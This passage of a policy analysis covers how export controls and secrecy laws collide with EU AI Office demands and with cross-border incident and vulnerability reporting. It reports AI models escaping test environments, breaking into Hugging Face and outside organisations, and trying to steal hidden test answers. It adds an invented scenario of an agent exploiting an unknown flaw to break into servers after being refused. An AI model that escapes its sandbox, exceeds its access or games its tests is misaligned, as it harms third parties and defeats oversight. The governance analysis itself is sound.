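| Unpublished training details | Registration if Z.ai licenses their use abroad; otherwise unclear | Probably a licence, or a ban if the technology is prohibited |

**Queries through an API** are the easiest form of testing to arrange. Z.ai keeps the weights in China and gives the institute an account, if necessary with some safeguards switched off. However, the spokesperson's exclusion refers to restricted models, so Z.ai should not assume it also covers a model trained on core data.

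A second uncertainty is whether the model's answers could themselves contain other listed technology. The draft restricts technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities and prohibits technology for AI-driven creation of malicious code. The ministry has said that API access does not export the large model's technology, but this doesn't settle the question for its answers. The question will rarely arise with ordinary customers, but it might arise as soon as a government laboratory starts testing hacking ability, so Z.ai should ask the ministry before that work starts.

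**A copy on foreign servers.** If UK AISI received the unreleased weights, it could examine how the model works internally and modify it for experiments. But installing a restricted model on the institute's computers, which are not part of Z.ai's own cloud, would be an export. Z.ai could argue that the work is joint research, which might qualify for an automatic licence, but the ministry doesn't say in its explanation whether an independent evaluation counts as joint research.

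It would be simpler for Z.ai to host the model on its own cloud servers abroad and give the testers controlled access. Z.ai could then probably qualify for the automatic licence. It could also publish the weights, but then the testing would no longer take place before release.

**Training details.** An evaluator may want to know what data a developer used, how it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and which abilities it tried to remove. Sharing a score or a general description would probably raise no problem. Unpublished code and detailed methods are much closer to the technology the catalogue is meant to control, and emailing them or explaining them in a meeting could have the same legal effect as sending a file of weights. Z.ai may share anything it has already published in a paper. It could answer other questions in general terms and apply for a licence only where the details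 matter.

As in Alder's case, none of this creates a true conflict with the Seoul commitments, because Z.ai could hire a domestic evaluator. Triolo describes a growing network of Chinese institutions that evaluate AI safety. If Z.ai used one of them, foreign governments would have to decide how far to trust an evaluation they had not carried out.

### What Americans may send to Zhipu

The Entity List names foreign organisations that the US government considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, added Zhipu and several subsidiaries in January 2025, saying their AI research advanced China's military modernisation. Zhipu disputed the factual basis for the decision.

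The listing requires a licence to send Zhipu any item "subject to" the Export Administration Regulations, including goods, software and technology that could otherwise go to China without one. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The listing doesn't bar Americans from meeting Zhipu's staff, buying its services or downloading its models, so an American evaluator may test a Z.ai model much as a British evaluator would.

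Sending a prompt that contains unpublished technical information to Zhipu's servers could be an export to the company. The evaluator can avoid this by running published weights on its own computers, because Zhipu then never receives the prompts.

Reporting the results is harder, because they may count as "technology" under the regulations. A test score alone probably doesn't, but a private memo explaining why a safeguard failed and how to retrain the model may well. The evaluator would then need a licence, which BIS is likely to refuse. The same applies to unpublished test software.

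The regulations generally exempt published information, so an American evaluator can publish its report for anyone to read, including Zhipu. It can also share open-source test software. The regulations also treat a manuscript as published when its author sends it to foreign co-authors intending to make it public, so American and Zhipu researchers can prepare a joint paper.

Publication works well for general methods but poorly for dangerous findings. An evaluator that discovers a way to make a Z.ai model help with a biological attack should tell the developer privately before anyone else learns of it. The US rules make that private warning legally risky, while a public warning would be lawful in most cases but could help attackers. An evaluator may also hesitate to warn the developer because Chinese rules on vulnerabilities can require companies to report flaws to the state.

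An American AI company faces the same restrictions and may not send Zhipu unpublished weights, safety code or detailed training methods without a licence. Under the better reading of the rules, giving Zhipu hosted access to a model is probably not an export, but after the June order few companies would want to test that reading with a Chinese competitor on the Entity List.

UK AISI has more freedom and can generally send Zhipu its own British findings. But US rules still apply to American technology abroad, so the institute might need a US licence to share a report that contains unpublished material from an American evaluator.

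### The effect on safety cooperation

Chinese contacts in Shanghai asked Graylin for removal from US restriction lists more often than for anything else. Several argued that US limits on computing power also harm safety, because a laboratory short of chips has fewer to spare for testing. The argument is plausible but self-interested. The same laboratories reportedly see existing safety rules as a burden, so they might well use additional chips to train stronger models.

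Graylin nevertheless supports conditionally removing a few less sensitive companies from the lists as a trial, and also supports a shared vocabulary for incidents and a jointly recognised set of safety tests. Sceptics object that delisting would transfer real capability in exchange for goodwill. This objection is strong in Zhipu's case because the company was listed on military grounds, and delisting would permit far more than safety work requires. A licence policy that let evaluators send test results and warnings about dangerous flaws would address the problem directly and leave the chip restrictions in place.

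A shared set of tests may not need a new policy. BIS already exempts some less sensitive technology and software from the Entity List's licence requirement when companies release it to develop standards they intend to publish. Several of Graylin's contacts volunteered support for an international standard for safety evaluation, and the Chinese draft offers easier licensing for work on international standards. American and Chinese developers could therefore probably write the tests together, but an American who found a serious flaw while running them on a Z.ai model might still need a licence to explain it to the company.

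## Answering a foreign regulator when home law restricts disclosure

The EU AI Office can demand access to a model, whereas UK AISI can only ask for it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power, through the AI Office, to demand documents, test general-purpose models and fine companies that refuse. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in June that information requests and, where necessary, model access "will become mandatory", according to Agence Europe.

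A company that has only pledged to allow outside testing can choose another tester or delay the release. It has neither option when the AI Office demands a specific file by a set date. If the company's home state forbids disclosure, the EU could penalize it for withholding the file, or the home state could penalize it for handing the file over.

### What the AI Office can demand

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask developers for the documentation the Act requires them to keep, and for any other information it needs to judge compliance. The developer "shall supply the information requested" by the deadline.

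If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The AI Office can also do so to investigate "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can then ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. The developer may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can accept and make binding.

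The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedural details. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for everything the developer's own employees can reach, including weights, source code and the servers that run the model. It can also ask to inspect and change the model's internal state during use.

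An American company would normally use filters and logs to comply with export controls. But the regulation forbids constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". It also allows the Commission to have logging switched off where necessary to protect the evaluation. The company might then be unable to show the US Commerce Department what it had exported.

The Commission can also appoint independent experts, and will probably need to. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office's safety team had 38 people in July. The Commission can draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts, whose countries include the United States, Canada, Ukraine and China, according to its own list. A recipient's citizenship matters under US export rules, so a licence to share technology with Commission officials might not cover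 every expert. A developer can object to an expert only on the Act's criteria, such as expertise and independence.

Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a developer that ignores an information request, gives misleading answers or denies access to a model, even if the developer has broken no safety rule. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). PPC Land reports that the full powers start only in August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025.

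In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the European market before it opens formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and an infringement seems likely at first sight.

### What a company can do if it may not answer

The regulation has no exception for companies whose home law forbids disclosure. Its confidentiality rules protect business secrets, but they don't help a company that is barred from exporting the information, because sending it to the Commission is itself an export.

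The rules on deadlines are more useful. When it sets a deadline, the Commission must consider "all relevant elements of fact and law", which could include a foreign licensing requirement. It may grant more time if the company asks before the deadline and gives good reasons. An extension could cover the nine weeks that a Chinese technology licence can take, but it would not help if the home state refused the licence.

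The company should therefore raise the problem early, send what it lawfully can and identify what it is leaving out. If it omits a section without saying so, the Commission could treat the answer as incomplete or misleading. A whistleblower might also reveal the omission through the tool that the AI Office has launched, which Mätzler mentions in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

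A company that discloses the omission could still be fined, but it can argue for a smaller fine because the Act requires fines to be proportionate.

### The first requests and the incidents behind them

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, dates the Commission's first formal requests to 24 August. Developers of the most capable models received extra questions. Virkkunen confirmed the requests that week but did not name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

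Two incidents from the summer led to closer questioning of OpenAI and Anthropic. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models. According to The Next Web, the models exploited an unknown flaw in third-party software to reach the internet, then tried to steal the hidden answers to their test. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

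Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests after deciding that the documents they had provided voluntarily were insufficient. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) had reported on 9 October that the Commission was demanding information from the two companies. In November, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) described further questions about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes the companies had made since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

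*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against both companies could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing their replies.

As of 6 December 2026, no company is publicly known to have refused a request because of its home state's law. The replies are not public, so a company may have withheld something on legal grounds without outsiders knowing. The questions reported so far are relatively easy to answer under American law because they mostly concern security practices and past events. A demand for unreleased weights or working attack methods would be harder to meet, but the press has reported no such demand.

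### Whether the AI Act covers incidents during testing

OpenAI and Anthropic could dispute the requests without mentioning American law. Both incidents happened during testing, and the AI Act exempts research. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think this puts the incidents outside the Act's scope. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, raises a similar doubt about the report OpenAI sent to the Commission.

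Article 2(8) supports the lawyers' view most strongly. It excludes research, testing and development of a model from the Act before the model goes on the market. The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and neither company planned to let its model attack anyone.

The Commission's best argument comes from Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", sale or use. The duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Stanciuc reports a similar theory from people familiar with the matter, who said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

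Both readings are plausible, and a court may have to choose between them. Its choice could depend largely on which models the companies were testing. If Europeans could already use a model when it escaped, the developer would struggle to claim that the incident happened before release. The Commission could also ask how a company assesses the risks of the models it already sells, and use the incident as evidence.

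A developer that disputes the Act's reach should still be careful about refusing to answer. The Commission may need the information to decide whether the exemption applies, and it can fine the company separately for refusing. The company can answer while stating that it doesn't accept the Commission's jurisdiction. But if home law allows disclosure only when a foreign law requires it, the choice is harder, because by answering, the company would be relying on a duty it denies having.

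### American laws that could forbid an answer

The United States has no general law against answering foreign regulators. Companies can send most unpublished technical information to EU countries without an export licence, and the government isn't currently enforcing any general control on model weights. An American developer can therefore usually explain to the AI Office how it protects its servers or what went wrong in a test.

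An "is informed" letter could quickly change this. The June order against Anthropic applied to every foreign person, so it would have covered Commission officials and the experts they appointed. It ended about a month before the Commission gained its powers, so Anthropic never had to choose between obeying the order and answering the Commission.

Other restrictions depend on what an answer contains. If test results include controlled weapons data, a company may need to remove those passages or apply for a licence, even if it can send the rest of the file to Brussels.

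Classification is a more complete barrier, because no ordinary export licence permits a company to give classified information to a foreign regulator. But the government can't classify a company's research merely because it would prefer secrecy. Under Executive Order 13526, the government must own or control the information, or the information must have been produced by or for it. A developer's own test results normally meet none of these conditions, though the results of classified tests that American agencies run on the model may well qualify.

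Nuclear weapons are an exception. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about their design, and the government has long maintained that this includes information private researchers produce on their own. A record of a model's accurate answers about bomb design could therefore be restricted as soon as it is created.

A developer should keep classified test results separate from its own. It can then give its own results to the AI Office and refer the office to the US government for the rest. If the developer combines the two in one report, it may have to withhold the whole report while officials review it.

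The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids American communications and cloud companies from giving the contents of customers' messages to foreign governments. It is unclear how far the Act covers conversations with a chatbot, so a developer should check before sending the AI Office records of what users typed. Logs of internal tests are easier to share because they don't contain customers' messages.

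Political pressure could also discourage a company from answering. Soares reported that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law. A threat of retaliation against the EU doesn't prohibit a company from replying, but it might encourage the company to test how firmly the Commission will insist on an answer.

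### Chinese laws against answering foreign authorities

China, unlike the United States, has a general rule on disclosure to foreign authorities. Article 36 of its Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from the Chinese authorities. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, has a similar rule for personal information. Neither article sets a deadline for approval.

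The Data Security Law defines data as any record of information, so Article 36 covers test results, security reports and probably model weights, whether or not the information is secret or technically advanced. A Chinese developer could need approval to send the AI Office a description it could freely publish on its website.

The Chinese term for law enforcement, *zhifa*, commonly includes enforcement by administrative agencies. The AI Office very probably counts as a law enforcement body because it investigates companies and can have them fined. UK AISI does neither, so a Chinese company could need approval under Article 36 to send a test report to the AI Office but not to share the same report with UK AISI.

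The distinction also affects hosted access. Article 36 is separate from the export licensing rules, so it may still apply where China's October proposal would exempt such access from licensing. The answers come from a model stored in China, so a developer under investigation by the AI Office should ask whether those answers are data that it needs approval to provide.

Companies can partly avoid this problem by storing documentation abroad. The AI Act requires most developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy of the model's technical documentation for the AI Office. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law applies to data stored in China, so it doesn't obviously cover a copy already in Europe. A Chinese company must still follow the country's ordinary data-transfer rules when it sends the copy, and officials may object if it does so only after a request arrives.

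Few developers based in China would risk breaking the Data Security Law to satisfy a regulator in Brussels, because Chinese authorities can suspend a company's business or revoke its licence. Judged by fines alone, a large developer might find it cheaper to break that law than the AI Act. The maximum fine for a breach of Article 36 is 5 million yuan, well under a tenth of the AI Act's €15 million. Fines under China's Personal Information Protection Law are higher, reaching 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover.

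The table compares the position of American and Chinese developers under these rules.

| What the AI Office requests | American developer | Chinese developer with data in China |
|---|---|---|
| Description of security practices | Usually free to answer | Approval under the Data Security Law |
| Test results with dangerous technical details | Licence possible; barred if classified | Approval; perhaps also an export licence |
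| Hosted access to a model | Usually free to give; the government may claim a licence is needed if a letter applies | Outside the October export draft if the model is only restricted; unclear under the Data Security Law |
| Copy of unreleased weights | Licence if a letter or a new control applies | Approval; also a licence under the October draft if the model is restricted |
| Records of users' conversations | The Stored Communications Act may forbid it | Approval under both data laws |

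Virkkunen has not named the developers that received requests, so it isn't publicly known whether the Commission has yet sent one to a developer bound by these Chinese rules.

### The dispute over Chinese audit papers

American regulators spent two decades trying to overcome similar Chinese restrictions. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors, including foreign ones, of companies listed in the United States. Chinese audit firms registered with the board but did not let it inspect them. Chinese officials regarded inspections by a foreign regulator as a threat to sovereignty and state secrets. Rules from 2009 required audit papers to stay in China and put Chinese regulators in charge of any inspection there.

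The dispute became urgent around 2011, when investors and regulators suspected fraud at a series of Chinese companies listed in the United States. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked the companies' auditors for their working papers. The Chinese affiliates of the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) refused, arguing that they could be prosecuted in China for handing the papers over.

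In January 2014 an SEC administrative judge, Cameron Elliot, barred the four affiliates from practising before the agency for six months. He ruled that a refusal could be wilful even if the firm was trying to obey Chinese law. In his view, the firms had shown "gall" rather than good faith by building large businesses when they knew they might one day be unable to cooperate with an American investigation.

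The ban never took effect. The firms appealed, and in February 2015 they settled with the SEC. Each paid $500,000 and agreed to follow a procedure for supplying papers through the Chinese securities regulator. This gave SEC investigators a way to obtain files in particular cases, but the PCAOB still couldn't carry out regular inspections.

Congress then threatened the auditors' clients. In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that employees had fabricated a large part of its sales. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, signed that December, required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB couldn't inspect its auditor for three years in a row. In 2022 the SEC began naming companies at risk of a ban, and by the end of July they included Alibaba.

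On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The board could choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete working papers and interview the firms' staff. Inspectors could view but not copy some sensitive information, such as personal data. More than 30 inspectors worked in Hong Kong from September to November, and in December the board announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. It later reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it examined.

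China gave up more than the United States did, accepting the PCAOB's right to choose the files and see them without redactions after years of insisting on control. The Americans agreed to work outside mainland China, to let Chinese officials help arrange documents and interviews, and to follow the restrictions on copying. Each government could present the result as a success. The PCAOB stressed its complete access, and the Chinese regulator stressed that the Americans would obtain papers through Chinese officials.

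Some of the most sensitive companies left the American market. Two weeks before the signing, five state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would delist from the New York Stock Exchange. They gave commercial reasons such as low trading volumes, but leaving also prevented American inspectors from examining their future audits.

The threat of delisting produced the settlement after fines and suspensions of auditors had failed. It worked because it put pressure on companies that the Chinese government wanted to protect, and because that government could change the rule. The EU can make a similar threat, to remove models from a large market. However, European businesses depend on a few American and Chinese developers, so a ban would quickly hurt the EU as well. American investors could buy other shares more easily than a European company could replace the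 best available model. The US government could also retaliate more forcefully than China did over audits.

AI evaluations also go out of date faster than audit papers. The PCAOB waited twenty years for access, and old audit papers were still useful as evidence. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 within three months, so an evaluation that arrived even two years late would describe a model nobody used any more.

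Files from AI tests can also be more dangerous than audit papers because they may contain instructions for an attack, so the protocol's compromise on copying is especially useful for them. European officials could read a sensitive report at the developer's offices in the United States, or in a secure room in Europe, without keeping a copy. Showing them the report would still be an export, but the US government might license a viewing more readily than a permanent transfer.

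Judge Elliot's reasoning applies more directly here, although it doesn't bind anyone in Europe. A developer that enters the European market knows that the AI Office may demand its files. If it already knows that its home state may forbid it to answer, it can't easily claim that the conflict was a surprise.

### The Microsoft Ireland case and the CLOUD Act

In December 2013 a federal magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for the contents of a Microsoft email account in a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States but withheld the emails, which were on a server in Dublin. It argued that the Stored Communications Act did not authorise warrants for data abroad, and that prosecutors should ask Ireland for help under a treaty.

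The lower courts ruled for the government, reasoning that Microsoft could retrieve the emails from its offices in the United States, so the warrant required no search in Ireland. Microsoft agreed to a contempt finding so that it could appeal, and in July 2016 a federal appeals court ruled in its favour. The full court then split four to four on whether to rehear the case, which left the ruling in place. Judges elsewhere in the country declined to follow it, so the government's access to an email could depend on which court issued the warrant.

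The U.S. Supreme Court heard the case on 27 February 2018. Ireland told the justices that it would consider a treaty request promptly, but did not claim that Irish law made disclosure a crime. Several justices suggested that Congress was better placed to solve the problem. Less than four weeks later, Congress passed the CLOUD Act as part of a spending bill. Prosecutors obtained a new warrant under the act, and the Court dismissed the case as moot.

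The CLOUD Act requires American communications and cloud companies to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. It also lets the United States make agreements with countries whose laws meet certain standards. If a warrant would make a company break the law of one of those countries, the company can sometimes ask the court to cancel it. The judge weighs both countries' interests under a list of comity factors.

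The agreements also relax an American prohibition. Before the CLOUD Act, British police investigating a crime in London usually had to ask the US government for help obtaining messages from an American email company, even if both the suspect and the victim were British. This often took many months. Under an agreement that took effect in October 2022, British authorities can send orders for data about serious crimes directly to American companies. Australia has a similar agreement.

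Both sides had reason to settle before the Supreme Court ruled. The government could have lost the power, nationwide, to obtain emails stored abroad, and technology companies could have been left with conflicting laws and no procedure for resolving them. Microsoft and several competitors supported the CLOUD Act while the case was pending. Microsoft gave up its objection to using a warrant to obtain emails stored in Dublin, so the government got what it had asked for. The companies gained clearer rules, and foreign governments gained a chance to obtain data faster.

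The case is a weaker precedent for the AI Office than it appears. Microsoft's home state wanted the data and could change the law to get it. In a dispute with the AI Office, the home state would want to keep the information from a foreign regulator, and European legislators can't repeal an American or Chinese prohibition. Ireland's position was also milder than an export ban or classification order, so Microsoft didn't face prosecution abroad for complying.

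The agreement with Britain is a closer model, because the United States lifted its own restriction for a government it trusted. A similar agreement on AI could allow developers to answer certain European requests without a separate licence for each one. The existing agreements cover only orders for data about serious crimes, so they don't apply when a regulator asks whether a developer tests its models properly.

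## Reporting incidents and vulnerabilities across borders

After a serious incident, a company has to report without being asked, often before it understands what happened. When the EU AI Office requests information, by contrast, the company knows what the regulator wants and by when. Deadlines for incident reports range from one hour under some Chinese rules to fifteen days in California, and a report to one government doesn't meet another's requirements.

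Incident reports describe harm that has already happened, while vulnerability reports describe flaws that somebody could still exploit. Vulnerability reports are therefore more dangerous if attackers obtain them, and some laws restrict who may receive them. When an AI model breaks into a computer system, both kinds of report may be necessary.

### Deadlines for reporting harm

The EU's Code of Practice, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets four reporting deadlines based on the type of harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights. Each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable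 suspicion that the model led to the harm is enough, so the company can't wait to finish investigating.

The first report covers the harm, the chain of events, the model and the company's response. The root-cause analysis can follow in the updates, due at least every four weeks, or in the final report, due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. A signatory may redact only what other EU law requires it to withhold, so an American secrecy order or a Chinese data law does not justify a redaction. The deadlines apply "save in exceptional circumstances", a phrase the Code does not define. A company under a court order at home to keep silent could try to rely on this exception.

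Developers that haven't signed the Code must still report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" under Article 55 of the AI Act. The European Commission (2025) said in draft guidance that this duty is separate from the one in Article 73, which covers high-risk AI systems. The Commission has also published a reporting template for the most capable models, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

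In California, SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. But few incidents qualify. The California Legislature limited the term to four situations:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
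- harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- deception by a model to escape its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

If thieves steal a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the developer owes a report in Europe within five days and none in California.

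California's reports also stay in the United States. The state may pass them to its legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government, according to the text of the law at Counsel Stack, a legal database. Foreign governments aren't on the list, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the state will publish an anonymised annual summary, which will come too late to help another country respond to an attack.

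New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that developers must report within 24 hours, as in California, when death or serious injury is imminent, and may correct their first report later.

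The starting point of the reporting period matters as much as its length. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), written before the amendment, quoted a version in which the 72 hours begin once the company has determined that an incident occurred. A company that counts from its first well-founded suspicion will be on time under either version and will avoid later disputes about when it made that determination.

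China's deadlines are much shorter, but they cover cybersecurity incidents, not AI harms in general. The government issued the rules on 11 September 2025, and since 1 November they have applied to domestic and foreign network operators in China, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). Operators of critical information infrastructure have one hour to report to their supervising department and the police. Other operators have four hours to report to the provincial cyberspace office, which passes the most serious cases to the national authorities within another hour.

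Lawyers disagree about which incidents China's reporting deadlines cover. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come Into Effect* (2025) says the deadlines apply to "relatively major" incidents and above. Morgan Lewis agrees and gives the example of a leak of more than a million people's data. But Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* says they cover incidents of any severity. The narrower reading is more practical, since otherwise operators would have to report trivial incidents within hours. An operator that can't tell within four hours how serious an incident is should report it anyway.

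| Rule | Who receives the report | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | State office | 72 hours |
| California and New York, imminent danger to life | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
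| China, critical infrastructure operators | Supervising department and police | 1 hour |
| China, other network operators | Provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours |

### What the pledges leave open

The Seoul text includes a loose promise to share information, and the Hiroshima code has a clause on reporting incidents, but neither sets a deadline. The OECD has drawn up a common format for reporting AI incidents, and the Commission wants European reporting to match it where possible. A shared format would make reports from different countries easier to compare, but it wouldn't require anyone to submit them.

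A company can strengthen its pledge by naming in its safety framework who will receive its incident and vulnerability reports. California makes that promise legally binding, so the wording should allow for delays required by law. "We will notify UK AISI within three days, or as soon as the law permits" is safer than an unconditional three-day deadline, and readers still know what to expect.

Some dangerous events fall outside both the laws and the pledges. If a company learns during testing that its model can defeat a widely used security system, but nobody has been harmed, none of the deadlines in the table will normally apply, and the company must decide for itself whom to tell.

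### China's rules on undisclosed flaws

Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker privately and wait for a fix before publishing. Many allow about 90 days. Since 1 September 2021, China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities have added the state to this process.

A company that makes a network product, meaning almost any hardware or software that connects to a network, must report flaws in it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The report covers the product, the affected versions, and the flaw's technical features, likely harm and reach. If the flaw is in a component from another supplier, the company must also tell that supplier immediately. The ministry's platform passes reports to the police ministry's network security centre and to CNCERT, the national computer emergency team.

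The regulations also bar researchers from publishing programs designed to exploit a flaw and, generally, from publishing the flaw itself before a fix exists. Article 9 forbids them to share undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. A Chinese laboratory whose model finds a flaw in an American web browser may therefore warn the browser's maker, but it may not warn UK AISI or a foreign AI company until the flaw is public.

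Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which has applied since 11 September 2026, also requires early reporting. Manufacturers have 24 hours to warn a national cyber response team and the EU agency ENISA about a flaw in their product that attackers are already exploiting, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. Before the law passed, security experts objected that governments would be collecting details of unrepaired flaws. The EU duty is narrower than the Chinese one because it covers only flaws that are already being exploited and doesn't stop manufacturers from warning others.

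### Alibaba Cloud and Log4j

On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, emailed the Apache Software Foundation about a flaw in Log4j, a free program that records what other software does. Developers had built Log4j into a vast number of products. An attacker could take over a server by getting Log4j to record a specially written line of text.

Apache's volunteers began working on a fix. On 8 December Chen wrote again to warn them that people were discussing the flaw on Chinese social media, and urged them to hurry. A working attack appeared publicly the next day, and Apache published its first fix within about a day. The internet company Cloudflare later found signs of attacks dating back to 1 December.

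The Chinese industry ministry said it had learned of the flaw on 9 December from another cybersecurity organisation. On 22 December, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud from its threat-information partnership for six months because the company had not reported the flaw promptly. Alibaba Cloud replied that its engineer had followed industry practice by writing to Apache. It admitted that it had not realised at first how serious the flaw was, and promised to improve its reporting.

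Chinese law allowed the engineer's email, because Apache maintained the software and Article 9 lets researchers tell a product's maker. Alibaba Cloud could have written to Apache and the ministry on the same day, so the two duties did not truly conflict. The company may not have broken the two-day rule, which applies to makers of products. Log4j was Apache's, although Alibaba Cloud probably used it in its own products. The known penalty was the loss of a partnership, not a fine, so it didn't settle how broadly the rule applies.

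Other Chinese companies still learned from the suspension to tell the ministry early. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced where the reports go. It found that CNCERT shares vulnerability information with partners that include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. In 2022, Microsoft had observed that Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws, and thought the new reporting rules were a likely reason. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated Log4j, worried that same year that the rules gave Beijing time to exploit flaws before others could fix them.

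The study is good evidence that Chinese intelligence can obtain the reports. The evidence that it uses them for attacks is weaker, because hackers could be finding more flaws for other reasons, and nobody outside the Chinese government can match a particular attack to a particular report. The Log4j case can't resolve this, because the ministry says it learned of the flaw only on the day the attack became public.

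### One flaw and three companies, hour by hour

A customer of Alder, the invented Californian developer, uses an AI agent that runs on Alder's model to move files between offices. In February 2027, a server refuses the agent's connection. The agent finds an unknown flaw in the server's file-transfer program and uses it to break in, then breaks into other organisations the same way. The case resembles the Hugging Face break-in, which the EU AI Office questioned OpenAI about. The company said in August 2026 that it could have reacted sooner to prevent that hack (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

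Two other invented companies also have duties. Linden, in Germany, makes the file-transfer program. Birch, in Hangzhou, builds the program into a storage product that it sells in China and the EU. The agent has also broken into Birch's servers. The hours in the table run from when Alder learns that its model was involved.

| Hour | What happens or falls due |
|---|---|
| 0 | Alder learns that its model broke into several systems and that a Dutch port has stopped work |
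| 1 | Alder sends Linden the details of the flaw |
| 6 | Birch discovers the break-in and finds the same flaw in its own product |
| 10 | Birch's incident report to the provincial cyberspace office (hour 7, to other authorities, if the servers are critical infrastructure) |
| 25 | Linden's early warning to the EU's cyber authorities |
| 30 | Birch's early warning to the same authorities, which Chinese law may forbid |
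| 33 | A New York clinic tells Alder that the failure of its systems injured a patient |
| 48 | Alder's first report to the EU AI Office |
| 54 | Birch's report on the flaw to the Chinese industry ministry |
| 57 | Alder's warning to suitable authorities in California and New York, if more injuries are imminent |
| 60 | Linden publishes a fix |
| 73 and 78 | Fuller notifications from Linden and then Birch to the EU's cyber authorities |
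| 105 | Alder's report to New York |
| 393 | Alder's report to California |

**Alder's duties.** Alder can argue that the disruption is not "irreversible" because the port will recover, so the break-ins fall under the five-day deadline rather than the two-day one. But Alder can't know on the first day how long the port will be closed, so it should plan for two days. It doesn't have to report to California or New York until the clinic calls, because a port closure alone doesn't meet California's definition of a critical safety incident unless the damage is enormous, and New York's law uses much of the same language. The injury probably makes the case a loss of control that caused bodily harm.

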